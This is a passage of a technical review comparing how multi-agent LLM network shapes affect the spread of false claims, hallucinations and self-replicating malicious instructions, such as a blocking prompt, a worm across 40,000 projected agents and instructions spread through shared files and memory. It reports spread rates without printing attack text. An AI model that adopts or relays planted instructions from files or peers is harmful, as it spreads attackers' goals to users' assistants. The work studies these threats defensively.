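A copying model fits NetSafe's six-agent results poorly when there is one attacker. Ranking the five graphs by threshold gives the order chain, tree, cycle, wheel, complete, which has a Kendall's tau of 0.2 with the measured order on Fact. The tau is low mainly because the complete graph should come last but came second. With two attackers, the complete graph dropped to fourth, and tau rises to 0.6. A fraction rule with a cutoff between 20% and 40% of neighbours fits that drop better.

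### Enough links for accuracy, few enough for safety

Honest neighbours also help agents correct their own mistakes, an effect the threshold leaves out. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) combines the two effects. In its model, each agent forms an opinion that is right with probability p, reads its neighbours' independent opinions and takes the majority. This sets a minimum number of neighbours for any target accuracy. With p = 0.65 and a target of 90%, an agent needs 16 neighbours.

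Safety depends on a growth factor for false claims, qτλ, where q is the chance that an agent exposed to a claim adopts it and τ is the exposure an agent carrying the claim creates along each link before correcting itself. A claim takes hold if this factor exceeds 1. Niu and colleagues prove that if every agent needs at least k neighbours to meet the accuracy target, λ cannot be below k, and the safest graph that meets the target is one in which every agent has exactly k neighbours. If qτk is 1 or more, no graph can be both accurate and safe.

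Their example uses 32 agents and τ = 0.12. Even the complete graph is safe when q = 1/6, but no graph with 16 neighbours per agent is safe when q = 2/3. When q = 1/3, safety depends on the graph. The table shows this last case and applies the same formula to 600 agents.

| Graph | Accuracy of the least-connected agent | Growth factor, 32 agents | Growth factor, 600 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 72% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
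| Star | 65% | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| 16 neighbours each | At least 90% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Complete | Over 90% | 1.24 | 24 |

The required number of neighbours does not depend on the size of the group, so a graph with 16 neighbours per agent meets both conditions at 32 agents and at 600. At both sizes, the complete graph fails the safety condition and the star fails the accuracy condition. Accuracy is probably lower than these figures, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Correlated opinions would raise the number of neighbours needed for accuracy, which could then exceed the number the safety condition allows.

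The threshold's ranking of graphs depends on τ staying fixed as links are added. If each agent instead has a fixed total influence, which it divides among its readers, the growth factor is the same for every graph in which each agent has at least one reader, so the threshold cannot rank them. The five-agent rates of Xie and colleagues fall between these two assumptions. A sender in their chain has one reader and a passing rate of 0.92. A sender in their complete graph has four readers and a passing rate of 0.37 for each, or 1.48 in total. That total is 1.6 times the chain's. It would be four times the chain's if influence per link were fixed, and equal to the chain's if total influence were fixed.

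Niu and colleagues checked their theory with 21,000 simulated runs of 32 agents, without language models. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the claim. When influence per link was fixed and q = 2/3, increasing the number of neighbours from 16 to 30 raised the share of runs with an outbreak from 27% to 58%. When total influence was fixed, the share ranged from 16% to 28% depending on the number of neighbours, although the growth factor was always 1.2. Graphs with the same threshold can therefore carry somewhat different risks.

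Their test with a real model, grok-4.3, used six agents and 36 invented questions. The agents were on a cycle, a graph with four neighbours each, or a complete graph. When one agent reported a false answer, an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of its immediate neighbours adopted it, respectively. The design almost guaranteed that the error would spread to more neighbours on graphs with more links. The experimenters told each agent how reliable its own source was, between 74% and 90%, and labelled the false report 80% reliable. Two of the six agents had a source below 80%, and the model chose the answer with the higher stated reliability in all 420 decisions, so a third of exposed neighbours adopted the false answer on every graph, however many there were. When the experimenters let 12 of the questions run to the end, the false answer reached 20% of the other agents on the cycle and 33% on both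 denser graphs, where it had reached every agent that could be convinced. The experiment shows that grok-4.3 can follow a stated rule, but not how readily it accepts a neighbour's answer when nobody supplies the percentages.

### A projection to 40,000 agents

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a spread model to extrapolate much further. They studied malicious instructions that copy themselves from one agent to another, and measured success rates between 40% and 84% on an isolated testbed, depending on the language model. They then projected the spread across 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active installations of the open-source agent software they had tested.

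The projection assumes that each agent meets five others per cycle, so a carrier initially produces between 2.0 and 4.2 new carriers per cycle. Zhang and colleagues had no measurements of how often owners would clean up infected agents, so they tried two values. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, between 95% and 97% of all agents end up as carriers. If they clean 50%, between 37% and 58% do.

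This calculation assumes every agent has the same number of contacts and does not specify which agents are linked. The projection can therefore compare numbers of contacts but not graphs. With 50% clean-up, the spread dies out at one contact per cycle and persists at two or more.

The missing data on which agents contact each other can matter more than any of the measured rates. With two contacts per cycle, the average success rate of 63% and 5% clean-up, the uniform model predicts thousands of carriers after 12 cycles. On a ring, where each agent always contacts the same two neighbors, the instructions could have reached at most 25 agents. Real agent platforms lie between these two cases, probably with a few very busy channels that act as hubs.

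The projection also assumes that a handoff is equally likely to succeed however many came before it. Zhang and colleagues tested chains of at most five handoffs. When agents had to rewrite the instructions in their own words, the text became vaguer as it was passed along, and each handoff succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 96% for the most reliable route. A constant rate is a fair assumption when agents pass on an exact copy, but it overestimates spread when they paraphrase.

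### Predictions checked with 1,000 agents

Checking a prediction about a large group directly requires running that group. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, both predicted and ran a group of 1,000 agents using Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent saw a political post and the number of its contacts that had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. Agents could not undo a share, so there was no recovery rate to estimate.

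Baumann and Starnini first tested the model one decision at a time. They varied the number of contacts, up to 155, and how many of them had shared the post, with 200 queries for each combination and about two million for each of four posts. As the number of contacts grew, more of them had to share before the model became more likely than not to do so, but they made up a smaller fraction of the total. It needed about 6 of 20 contacts, 9 to 15 of 50, or 12 to 18 of 152. A 15% rule would require 23 of 152. With 2 of 10 contacts sharing, the model shared at most 1% of the time. With 20 of 100, the same fraction, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. If agents respond to false claims in the same way, a large complete graph still gains protection from its honest majority, but less than it would if agents followed a fixed fraction.

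They then predicted how far each post would spread on three kinds of graph and ran the full groups to check the predictions. Two graphs had random links, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with five. The third had an average of about six contacts per agent and a few large hubs. Predictions that used the measured response for each number of contacts closely matched the full runs, including the share of initial sharers at which a post suddenly took over the group. Two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

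Predictions from a single averaged response did much worse. On the graph with hubs, the predicted takeover needed almost no initial sharers, while in the full runs the posts took over only when 6% to 15% of agents shared them at the start. Predictions of a post's final reach on that graph were off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points. The error disappeared on graphs where every agent had the same number of contacts and grew as the number of contacts became more unequal. Applying the response measured in one large group to every agent also failed.

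With the same model, number of agents and graphs, the ranking of the graphs still depended on the post. Three of the posts needed the most initial sharers to take over the sparse random graph and the fewest to take over the graph with hubs. The fourth, about gun ownership, took over the sparse graph starting with about 3% of agents but needed 6% on the denser random graph. An agent with three contacts shared that post 82% of the time after one contact had, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. One contact was therefore often enough for that post, as under copying, while the other three posts needed several.

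The predictions closely matched the outcomes, but in a setting that made prediction easier. As Baumann and Starnini point out, these agents had no memory and saw only a count, so the measurement captured everything that could influence them. Agents that read each other's arguments over many rounds would be harder to predict. The initial sharers were also chosen at random, whereas an attacker might choose a hub.

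Still, the check shows which small experiments might extend to larger graphs. Agents in two-way chains, cycles and binary trees have as few neighbours in a large network as in a small one, so a six-agent test covers almost every situation they would face in a single round. But the hub of a 60-agent star and every agent in a complete graph of 60 have 59 neighbours, far more than any agent in a six-agent test. An experimenter can fill that gap without running 60 agents, by sending one agent 59 messages at a time and varying the number of false ones from none to all. At 200 queries for each of the 60 settings, that takes 12,000 queries.

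## Measured spread of harmful prompts and hallucinations in larger groups

Four studies planted harmful content in running groups of between three and 500 agents and counted how many agents ended up carrying it. The groups are much smaller than the 40,000 agents in the AgentWorm projection because running agents takes far more computing than calculating the spread with a formula.

### A blocking prompt in five graphs

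In *CORBA*, an early example from February 2025, Zhou, Li and colleagues tested a prompt that makes an agent stop useful work, repeat pointless output and pass the prompt on to its neighbours. They recorded the share of agents blocked and the number of turns until that share stopped rising.

The largest system tested had ten agents, and every agent could read every message, as in a complete graph. The experiments used groups of three, five and ten on two agent frameworks and four models from 2023 to 2025, with ten trials per setting and a random starting agent. Averaged over frameworks and models, the prompt blocked 80% of agents in groups of three, 72% in groups of five and 61% in groups of ten. Dilution might explain the smaller share in larger groups, but the number of blocked agents still rose, from two or three in groups of three to about six in groups of ten. The time to the peak barely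 changed, from 1.6 turns to 1.9.

Zhou and colleagues then compared five graphs at a single size but do not state that size. All the percentages are multiples of one sixtieth, which would fit ten trials with six agents. The table averages their results over the four models. The last column shows results for a simpler baseline prompt.

| Graph | Agents blocked (%) | Turns to peak | Agents blocked, simpler prompt (%) |
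|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 71.7 | 6.1 | 42.1 |
| Tree | 79.6 | 5.8 | 45.0 |
| Chain | 82.9 | 6.0 | 44.2 |
| Cycle | 90.8 | 4.9 | 52.1 |
| Star | 95.0 | 4.0 | 74.6 |

The prompt spread fastest in the star with every model, and the star also ended with the most blocked agents with three of the four. Ranking the graphs by speed instead of final reach only swaps the tree and the chain, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.8. The tree ranks above the chain in final reach, but the order reverses if GPT-4 is excluded. NetSafe also found the star least safe, but in its Fact test the tree did worse than both the chain and the cycle.

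The "star" may again have been a wheel. The simpler prompt's effect peaked on the first turn, so the prompt probably affected only the starting agent and its immediate neighbours. With six agents and a random start, these agents would make up on average 44% of the group in a chain, a tree or a pure star, 50% in a cycle and 72% in a wheel. The measured values for the chain, tree and cycle are within about two percentage points of these figures, but the star's 74.6% is much closer to the wheel's 72% than to the pure star's 44%.

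### When final reach stops ranking graphs

Zhou and colleagues argue formally that their prompt eventually blocks every agent it can reach from the starting agent. If so, final reach is 100% in every connected two-way graph, but this doesn't mean that the graphs are equally safe. A chain of 600 agents would get the same score as a complete graph of 600, even though the chain could take 599 rounds to fail and the complete graph only one.

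The measured values stayed below 100%, perhaps because some agents ignored the prompt. In the random graph, the prompt may also have had no route to some agents. But the results already show some saturation, since the star is 22 points worse than the cycle with the simpler prompt and only 4 points worse with the stronger one.

Graphs can still differ in how fast the prompt spreads, even when it eventually reaches nearly every agent in all of them. The table compares the measured times with the average number of turns the prompt would need to reach every agent from a random start if it crossed every available link on each turn.

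| Graph | Measured turns to peak | Calculated, 6 agents | Calculated, 60 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 6.0 | 4.0 | 44.5 |
| Binary tree | 5.8 | 3.3 | 9 |
| Cycle | 4.9 | 3.0 | 30 |
| Star or wheel | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

At six agents, the calculated order matches the measured one, though the real prompt took about two turns longer in each graph. At 60 agents, the tree and the cycle would swap places, as they do when ranked by diameter, while the chain would still be slowest and the star fastest. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the graphs at a second size, so this is only a projection.

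### An instruction that travels in shared files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracks how a planted instruction spreads through groups of up to 30 agents. Each agent is the personal assistant of one simulated user and cannot message the others. Users ask their assistants to read and write files, and some of those files go to other users. An assistant that reads a file containing the instruction may save it to long-term memory and later copy it into a new file, where another assistant finds it. An agent counts as infected once it adopts the goal in the instruction.

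The main test used 36 simulated settings, such as a software team or a family event, with 3 to 12 agents and 10 to 20 time steps. In each setting, one agent started with an infected file, called the seed. The researchers then built three networks of 30 agents and ran each of four models once on each network. Each of these 12 runs started with three seeds, held by randomly chosen agents that were far apart, and lasted 51 to 55 steps.

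| Model | Infected, 3–12 agents | Infected, 30 agents | Reproduction number, steps 0–15 | Reproduction number, steps 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 90–100% | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% | 1.59 | 0.68 |

The higher shares in the larger networks don't show that size makes a group more vulnerable. The larger runs had three seeds instead of one and lasted almost four times as long. The researchers also designed the larger networks so that an outbreak would neither die out nor trivially reach every agent, and they advise against comparing the two sets of results directly.

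The figures also depend on the kind of goal planted and on the attack's use of an outside service that kept copies of the instruction intact. Most of the planted goals were harmless preferences or false beliefs. When the researchers repeated the small runs with goals that would damage security, the infected share fell to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without the outside service, only 21% of agents in small groups running DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked up both the goal and the instruction to pass it on.

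### The reproduction number

The reproduction numbers in the table come from the larger runs in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. A reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents that each infected agent infects. Like the spread threshold, R shows whether an outbreak grows (R above 1) or shrinks (R below 1), but researchers can measure it by counting transmissions in a real run. They have to count early transmissions because the average over a whole run is always below 1. Each infected agent catches the infection from at most one other agent, and the first catches it from none, so there are always fewer transmissions between agents than infected agents.

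With all four models, R started above 1 and fell below it as uninfected agents became scarce. Agents infected later also had less time to infect others. The early values are rough because each is based on 19 to 30 infected agents. Kimi-K2.6's value of 2.12 would be about 1.4 without one agent that infected 19 others.

An R measured in one graph can't be applied to another. In a two-way chain, every infected agent after the first has at most one uninfected neighbour, so R can hardly exceed 1 however susceptible the model is. In a complete graph of 600 agents, the first infected agent could infect 599 others. Each value in the table therefore describes a specific combination of model, network and work schedule.

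The number of infected agents grew roughly linearly, by about one every two steps. The main limit on growth was how often uninfected agents read infected files. In the small settings, only 18% to 55% of the files that uninfected agents read contained the goal, depending on the model, but an agent that read such a file adopted the goal 69% to 100% of the time. In the larger networks, the schedule allowed the whole group at most eight tasks per step. A network of 600 users would probably do more work at once, so the spread might not stay this slow.

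### A few agents cause most infections

Across the 12 larger runs, 318 of the 360 agents became infected. Of those, 53% infected no one, and the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. The imbalance is partly due to agents infected near the end, which had no time to infect others. But among agents infected by step 30, which had about 20 more steps to spread the instruction, 43% still infected no one and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions.

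Across the 12 runs, the top 20% of infected agents caused 69% of transmissions. They would have caused slightly more than half by chance if every infected agent had been equally likely to cause each transmission. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the top 20% caused 49%, no more than expected by chance, and no agent infected more than three others. With the other three models, the top 20% caused 65% to 80%.

The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 agents, and each was the most widely read agent in its run. Sometimes a single file led to most of the infections. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a file written at step 5 directly infected 14 agents over the next 41 steps. Together with the infections those agents caused, it accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in that run. The file acted as a hub and kept infecting agents long after its author had finished with it. A communication graph that shows only which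 users share files would not reveal the file's role.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* also reports that an agent's position determined when it was exposed but not whether it became infected. In 11 of the 12 runs, agents with more readers tended to become infected earlier, largely because the schedule gave them earlier and more frequent turns. Among agents with at least five turns, 93% of well-connected agents and 92% of poorly connected ones eventually became infected.

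Like final reach, this last comparison had little room to show a difference, because almost every agent was infected in most runs. The number of exposures is better evidence. Of the infected agents that did not start with a seed, 90% had read no file known to be infected before the one that infected them. One exposure was usually enough, whatever the agent's position in the graph, as in the copying models, where honest neighbours offer no protection. But these agents read files one task at a time and had little chance to compare an infected file with several honest answers to the same question.

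These results rank positions within a graph, not whole graphs. In the 36 small settings, the researchers correlated the infected share with network features such as size, mean degree and the longest route from the seed. The correlations were between −0.05 and 0.07 with all models pooled, but individual models showed opposite patterns. GPT-OSS-120B had more infections in larger and better-connected groups, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.46, while GPT-5.6 Luna had fewer where agents had more sharing partners (−0.41).

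The near-zero pooled result doesn't show that the graph is unimportant. The small networks all had random links, with about half of all possible links present, so they included no long chains, stars or large complete graphs. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an average of 98% of agents were infected, so there was almost no variation that network structure could account for.

### False claims from central agents

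A hallucination can spread through a group without any attacker. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let agents build their own network by persuading one another to accept links. The process favoured types of agent that already had many strong links, and it produced a few highly connected agents. The abstract mentions 100 agents, but the published settings start with four and add an average of 50 over 100 steps, for a total of about 54.

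Zhang and Krishnamurthy then kept the network fixed and ran it for five rounds on each of 50 questions, with every agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash. They counted how many agents gave hallucinated answers and how many gave correct ones. False claims spread faster and reached more of the network when they came from central agents than from peripheral agents, whose false claims often stayed contained. True claims also spread better from central agents.

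The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the text and the caption describe the plots differently. In the text, one plot is for false claims and the other for true claims. In the caption, one is for a network with reliable agents at the centre and the other for a network with unreliable agents there. Central agents may also have had advantages besides their position. Each link had its own budget for message length and reasoning, so an agent with strong links could send more text as well as reach more readers. In some networks, the central agents also had a different role, such as explaining answers instead of checking them.

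Like the file-sharing study, this one compares positions within a network. All the networks grew by the same rules, and the spread test used only one network size and did not include a chain or a tree.

### Chains, trees and hubs with 100 agents

In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) compared communication graphs among 100 agents running Llama 3.1 8B. At least 35% of the agents received a passage containing the right answer to a question. Each of the others randomly received a correct, incorrect or incomplete passage, or none. In each of ten rounds, agents read their neighbours' previous answers and chose between a right answer, a wrong answer and "don't know". Choosing the wrong answer counted as a hallucination.

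Most runs used a power-law graph, in which most agents have few links and a few have many (up to 50 here). The table shows the share of agents hallucinating at the end, grouped by how much they could write to each other.

| Questions | Answer only | Up to 50 tokens | Up to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| News events | 41% | 25% | 23% |
| Fiction | 46% | 25% | 21% |
| Facts that changed after training | 54% | 33% | 31% |

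Longer messages helped, and most of the gain came from the first 50 tokens. The answer-only results also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 41 percentage points, which means many runs must have ended with nearly all agents right or nearly all wrong. Cutting messages to bare answers would make a large complete graph practical to test, but it could also change the outcome as much as it did here.

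Jain and colleagues compared a chain, a tree and a power-law graph on the fiction questions. In all three, more agents ended up with the right answer when the correct passages went to influential agents, meaning the first agents in the chain, those near the root of the tree, and those with the most links in the power-law graph. Giving the passages to less influential agents made little difference, so this is again a ranking of positions.

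Jain and colleagues call the power-law graph a promising alternative to chains and trees, but when they assigned passages at random, its results varied more than those of the other two. A designer who cannot control which agents have good information might prefer a more predictable graph, even if its average result is worse.

Ten rounds are also too few to judge a chain of 100 agents, because the first agent's answer can reach at most ten others, while the root's answer in a binary tree of the same size can reach everyone in six rounds. The chain's result therefore depends heavily on which passages the agents started with, and a longer run could change its rank.

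Jain and colleagues also varied the number of agents from 10 to 500 and found no steady trend in how far truthful agents outnumbered hallucinating ones. On news and fiction, larger groups usually did better, but going from 100 agents to 500 did not reliably help. On facts that had changed since the model's training, larger groups did worse, perhaps because the agents shared the same outdated belief and reinforced each other's confidence in it.

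These runs appear to have used only the power-law graph. The study therefore compared the chain, tree and power-law graph at only one size, so it cannot show whether their ranking changes between 10 and 500 agents. A direct test would run the chain and the tree at the other sizes, with enough rounds for answers to cross the whole graph.

Jain and colleagues also developed a large-population approximation, which models the average share of agents that are truthful, hallucinating or unsure rather than each agent individually. They fitted it to the first 150 interactions in another network of 100 agents, running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and predicted how the truthful share would change. The average correlation between the predicted and observed shares was 0.93 for a simple version and 0.90 for one that also models how agents choose an answer.

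That is a good forecast for a network the researchers had already observed, but it does not test another size or graph. The equations also describe a graph only by how many links its agents have, not where those links lead, so they treat a cycle of 600 agents and 100 separate cycles of six as the same graph. In the separate cycles, however, a false claim can never leave the cycle where it starts.

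## Agreement and task performance in networks of about 100 agents or more

Experiments with about 100 agents usually test cooperation without an attacker. They measure how fast the agents agree or how well they do a task, so they can't directly rank graphs by safety, but they can show whether the graph still affects the results when there are many agents. Some also give every agent the same number of links, which separates the effect of distance between agents from the effect of reading more messages.

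### Ten networks of 100 agents

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) compared ten networks of 100 agents. One was a complete graph, and one was a lattice that linked agents only to their nearest neighbours. In the other eight, every agent had 19 links, arranged to maximise or minimise a property such as clustering, the share of an agent's neighbours that are also linked to each other.

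Fixing the number of links per agent rules out several competing explanations. In all eight graphs, each agent reads 19 others, a single dissenter makes up one nineteenth of what its neighbours read, and every agent has the same number of readers. The graphs differ only in which agents are linked, and therefore in how many steps separate them. Four have a mean path length of about 1.8, the shortest possible with 19 links per agent. The other four range from about 2.7 to 3.8. The lattice, at about 3.1, also seems to have roughly 19 links per agent.

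In each run, 80 randomly chosen agents started with one answer to a yes-or-no question about green energy, and the other 20 started with the opposite answer. One at a time, each agent saw its own previous answer and the percentages of its neighbours that agreed and disagreed, then answered again. A run ended when all 100 agents agreed or after 25 rounds. Each network had ten runs.

When the minority answer was "Yes", all ten networks reached consensus in every run, after about four or five rounds, but when it was "No", the networks differed widely. The table gives the numerical results that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert report, with path lengths calculated from their closeness scores. Betweenness measures how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others, and constraint measures how much an agent's contacts overlap.

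| Network | Mean path length | Clustering | Runs reaching consensus, "No" minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Highest betweenness for one agent | 2.7 | 0.73 | 40% |
| Most uneven constraint | 2.9 | 0.59 | 0% |
| Highest mean betweenness | 2.9 | 0.86 | 50% |
| Lattice | 3.1 | 0.73 | 100% |
| Highest clustering | 3.8 | 0.98 | 0% |

The lattice was the fastest of the ten networks, at 4.8 rounds on average. The two high-betweenness graphs took more than 14 rounds in the runs that succeeded. None of the four graphs with the shortest paths was faster than the lattice, though their results appear only in a plot.

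Path length does not explain this order. With a "No" minority, the complete graph never reached consensus despite having the shortest paths, and the lattice always did despite having longer paths than most of the others. The design also can't fully separate path length from clustering, because the four short-path graphs all have clustering of 0.18 or less and the long-path graphs all have 0.59 or more.

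The model's response to disagreement is a better explanation. In separate tests with ten peers, an agent that had answered "Yes" to this question switched half the time when 55% of its peers disagreed, while an agent that had answered "No" needed 95%. In the complete graph with a "No" minority of 20, each "No" agent reads 80 "Yes" answers among 99, or 81%, and each "Yes" agent reads 20% "No". Both figures are below those thresholds, so the group stays divided. With a "Yes" minority of the same size, each minority agent reads 81% "No", well above its 55% threshold, so the minority soon disappears.

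With only 19 neighbours, some agents happen to see a more one-sided set of answers. On average, one or two of the 20 "No" agents would have at most one other "No" agent among their neighbours. These agents would probably switch, adding to the pressure on the rest. The graph with the highest clustering is in effect five groups of about 20 whose members read nearly the same answers, so each group can get stuck like a small complete graph. This reasoning does not explain why the lattice was faster than the other graphs with 19 links.

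The agents seem to have been live copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, rather than response rules fitted to earlier answers. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert mention the high cost of repeated queries when discussing the limit of 100 agents. But the agents exchanged only percentages, so they could not use arguments to persuade each other.

The experiment used only one network size, so it can't show whether the order changes as networks grow. It may also understate the effect of distance in larger networks. At 100 agents, the lattice's mean path is 1.7 times the shortest possible with 19 links per agent. At 10,000 agents, a ring-shaped lattice with the same number of links per agent would have a mean path of about 260, roughly 80 times the shortest possible, which is about 3.3.

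### MacNet, from one node to 64

*Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) is an early study of how the graph affects the quality of work as the number of agents grows. Its system, MacNet, passes work forward along one-way links. An agent at each node produces a version of the work, and another agent on each link criticises it and gives instructions for the next version. Agents pass on only the finished version, without the discussion behind it, which keeps the amount each agent has to read manageable in dense graphs.

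The main comparison used about four nodes and GPT-3.5. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on multiple-choice questions (MMLU), short programs (HumanEval), whole software projects (SRDD) and sentences written from given words (CommonGen-Hard). In the layered graph, nodes form successive layers. The random graph is a complete graph with some links removed.

| Graph | MMLU | HumanEval | SRDD | CommonGen-Hard | Average |
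|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.688 | 0.524 | 0.805 | 0.591 | 0.652 |
| Complete (mesh) | 0.683 | 0.512 | 0.779 | 0.553 | 0.632 |
| Star | 0.446 | 0.555 | 0.768 | 0.738 | 0.627 |
| Chain | 0.663 | 0.372 | 0.806 | 0.590 | 0.608 |
| Tree | 0.342 | 0.488 | 0.804 | 0.772 | 0.602 |
| Layered | 0.278 | 0.494 | 0.762 | 0.718 | 0.563 |

The study concludes that denser graphs do better, with mesh first, then tree, then chain. This order holds only if the star counts as a kind of tree, as the study classifies it, which raises the average for trees to 0.614. Without the star, the tree's average is slightly below the chain's.

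The random graph scored higher than the mesh on all four tasks and took 52% less time. The suggested reason is that the mesh overloads agents with information, while a few random links still give distant agents a shortcut. But a four-node mesh has only six links, so removing one or two would probably not relieve much overload.

The task affected the ranking of the graphs more than density did. The tree was best at writing sentences and second worst on multiple-choice questions. Kendall's tau between the rankings on those two tasks is −0.47, so graphs that ranked high on one tended to rank low on the other.

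The researchers then increased the number of nodes from one to 64. Quality rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, and they suggest 16 nodes as a reasonable size. They fitted a separate curve to each kind of graph, but the text describes only the shape the curves share and does not rank the graphs at 64 nodes. If all the curves flatten, adding nodes beyond that point should not change the ranking much, although the graphs may level off at different levels of quality.

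The claim that the system supports more than a thousand agents depends on counting the critics, one per link, as agents. A 64-node mesh has 2,016 links and so 2,080 agents, while a 64-node chain has only 127 agents. The mesh therefore has about 16 times as many agents and 32 times as many rounds of criticism, so a better result could come from the extra work rather than the shape of the graph. It would be fairer to compare a chain and a mesh with equal numbers of agents or model calls.

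Depth hurts performance in this system, and the effect would probably grow with network size. Because agents pass on only the latest version, later agents can lose track of decisions made many steps earlier and sometimes restore what an earlier agent had replaced. The study gives this as the reason stars tend to do better than deeper trees with the same number of links. At four nodes, where the tree is one step deeper than the star, the star's average is only 0.025 higher. At 64 nodes, a binary tree is six steps deep, while a star is still one step deep.

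### Coordination tasks with 4 to 100 agents

Orogat and colleagues varied the graph and the number of agents on five tasks from the AgentsNet benchmark. In colouring, neighbouring agents must choose different colours. In matching, agents pair up with a neighbour. In vertex cover, the group must choose as few agents as possible so that every link has a chosen agent on at least one end. The other two tasks need agreement across the whole group. Leader election requires exactly one agent to become the leader, and consensus requires every agent to settle on the same value.

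The experiments used groups of 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents on several kinds of graph. Small-world graphs have mostly local links and a few long ones. Scale-free graphs have a few hubs. Delaunay graphs link points that lie close together on a plane, so they have long paths and no shortcuts. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of 100-agent groups on the three tasks that allow partial success.

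| Graph | Rounds allowed | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 15 | 98 | 68 | 81 |
| Scale-free | 11 | 97 | 68 | 85 |
| Hierarchy | 15 | 98 | 66 | 72 |
| Delaunay | 18–19 | 81 | 0 | 80 |

The Delaunay graph's zero on matching may be an error. The reported token count and running time are identical to those of its consensus run, so someone may have copied the wrong entry into the table. Without that value, the small-world and scale-free graphs have nearly equal scores on all three tasks, and the clearest differences are the low scores of the Delaunay graph on colouring and the hierarchy on vertex cover.

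The gaps between graphs changed in different directions when the network grew from 50 agents to 100. On colouring, the hierarchy's lead over the Delaunay graph grew from 5 points to 17. On vertex cover, the scale-free graph's lead over the hierarchy shrank from 23 points to 13. On matching, the hierarchy was 12 points ahead of the scale-free graph at 50 agents and 2 points behind at 100. Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the matching result is weak evidence of a reversal.

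Results change more with network size in leader election. The hierarchy and the complete graph succeeded only in very small groups, the Delaunay graph succeeded only in moderate and large ones, and the small-world and scale-free graphs failed at every size. A designer who tested with four agents would have chosen the hierarchy or the complete graph, both of which failed at 100. But each result is a single pass or fail, so one unlucky run could reverse it.

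The result was most stable for consensus, where only the complete graph succeeded consistently, taking three rounds at every size. The small-world graph also succeeded with four agents, but its three-round limit implies a diameter of 1, so it was itself a complete graph. The sparser graphs failed even though their round limits were long enough for a message to cross the network and return.

At 100 agents, agents in a complete graph agreed in three rounds in AgentsNet, but in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's study they never agreed within 25 rounds when the minority answer was "No". The difference in tasks probably explains this. The AgentsNet agents were trying to settle on one value together and could discuss it, whereas Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents each had an opinion to keep or give up and were not told to agree. A complete graph gives everyone the same information very quickly, which produces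 agreement only if the agents respond to that information in the same way.

The complete graph had only 24% success on matching at 50 agents. It had three rounds at that size, while the other graphs had at least 11. In the smaller groups, it had eight. Some of the apparent harm from density could therefore come from a lack of time to negotiate.

### An index that depends only on the graph

Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, compared a star with groups they call cliques, using an index of how equally agents take part in discussions. The gap between the two kept growing up to 100 agents, and was 0.565 at 50 agents and 0.661 at 100. However, the graph determines the index's value before any agent writes anything.

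The index, called the Hyperedge Irreducibility Score, applies to discussion threads with at least three members. It counts how many threads each member belongs to, then uses the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal those counts are within each thread. The coefficient is 0 when all counts are equal and approaches 1 when one member accounts for nearly all of the total. The index is 1 minus that coefficient, averaged over threads.

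In the clique condition, agents form new random groups of five in every round, and each agent joins one group. All the counts are equal, so the index is 1 at any size. In the star condition, the same hub joins every thread, and the other agents divide into groups of four that each discuss with the hub. If there are m threads, a thread contains one agent with a count of m and four with a count of 1. Adding up the differences between pairs, then dividing by the number of members times the total count, gives

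Gini = 4(m − 1) / (5(m + 4)).

The published gaps for stars of 50 and 100 agents follow entirely from how agents are assigned to threads. A star of 50 has 13 threads, which gives a gap of 48/85, or 0.565. A star of 100 has 25 threads, one of them a member short, and averaging over them gives 0.661. The gap would be 0.77 with 600 agents and can never exceed 0.8. The formula printed in the paper has a different denominator and would give 0.71 at 50 agents, so the published values evidently come from the standard formula. For 8, 16 and 24 agents, the standard formula gives gaps of 0.14, 0.31 and 0.40, above the published 0.089, 0.185 and 0.275, perhaps because the researchers built the smaller threads differently.

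Lu and colleagues tested 22 models from ten vendors, found almost the same index for all of them, and present this as evidence that the effect is universal. But the index had little room to vary between models, because no model chose which threads to join. The models' behaviour did differ greatly. When agents under identical conditions discussed whether to adopt a norm of stating their confidence and numbering their reasons, almost none of the GLM-5 agents adopted it, while almost all of the GPT-5.4 agents did.

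The names of the two conditions are also misleading. Members of a thread read each other, so the outer agents in this "star" have neighbours besides the hub, as in a wheel. The "cliques" are small groups that change every round, which lets information pass between them, so the condition resembles neither a complete graph of 100 agents nor a set of isolated groups.

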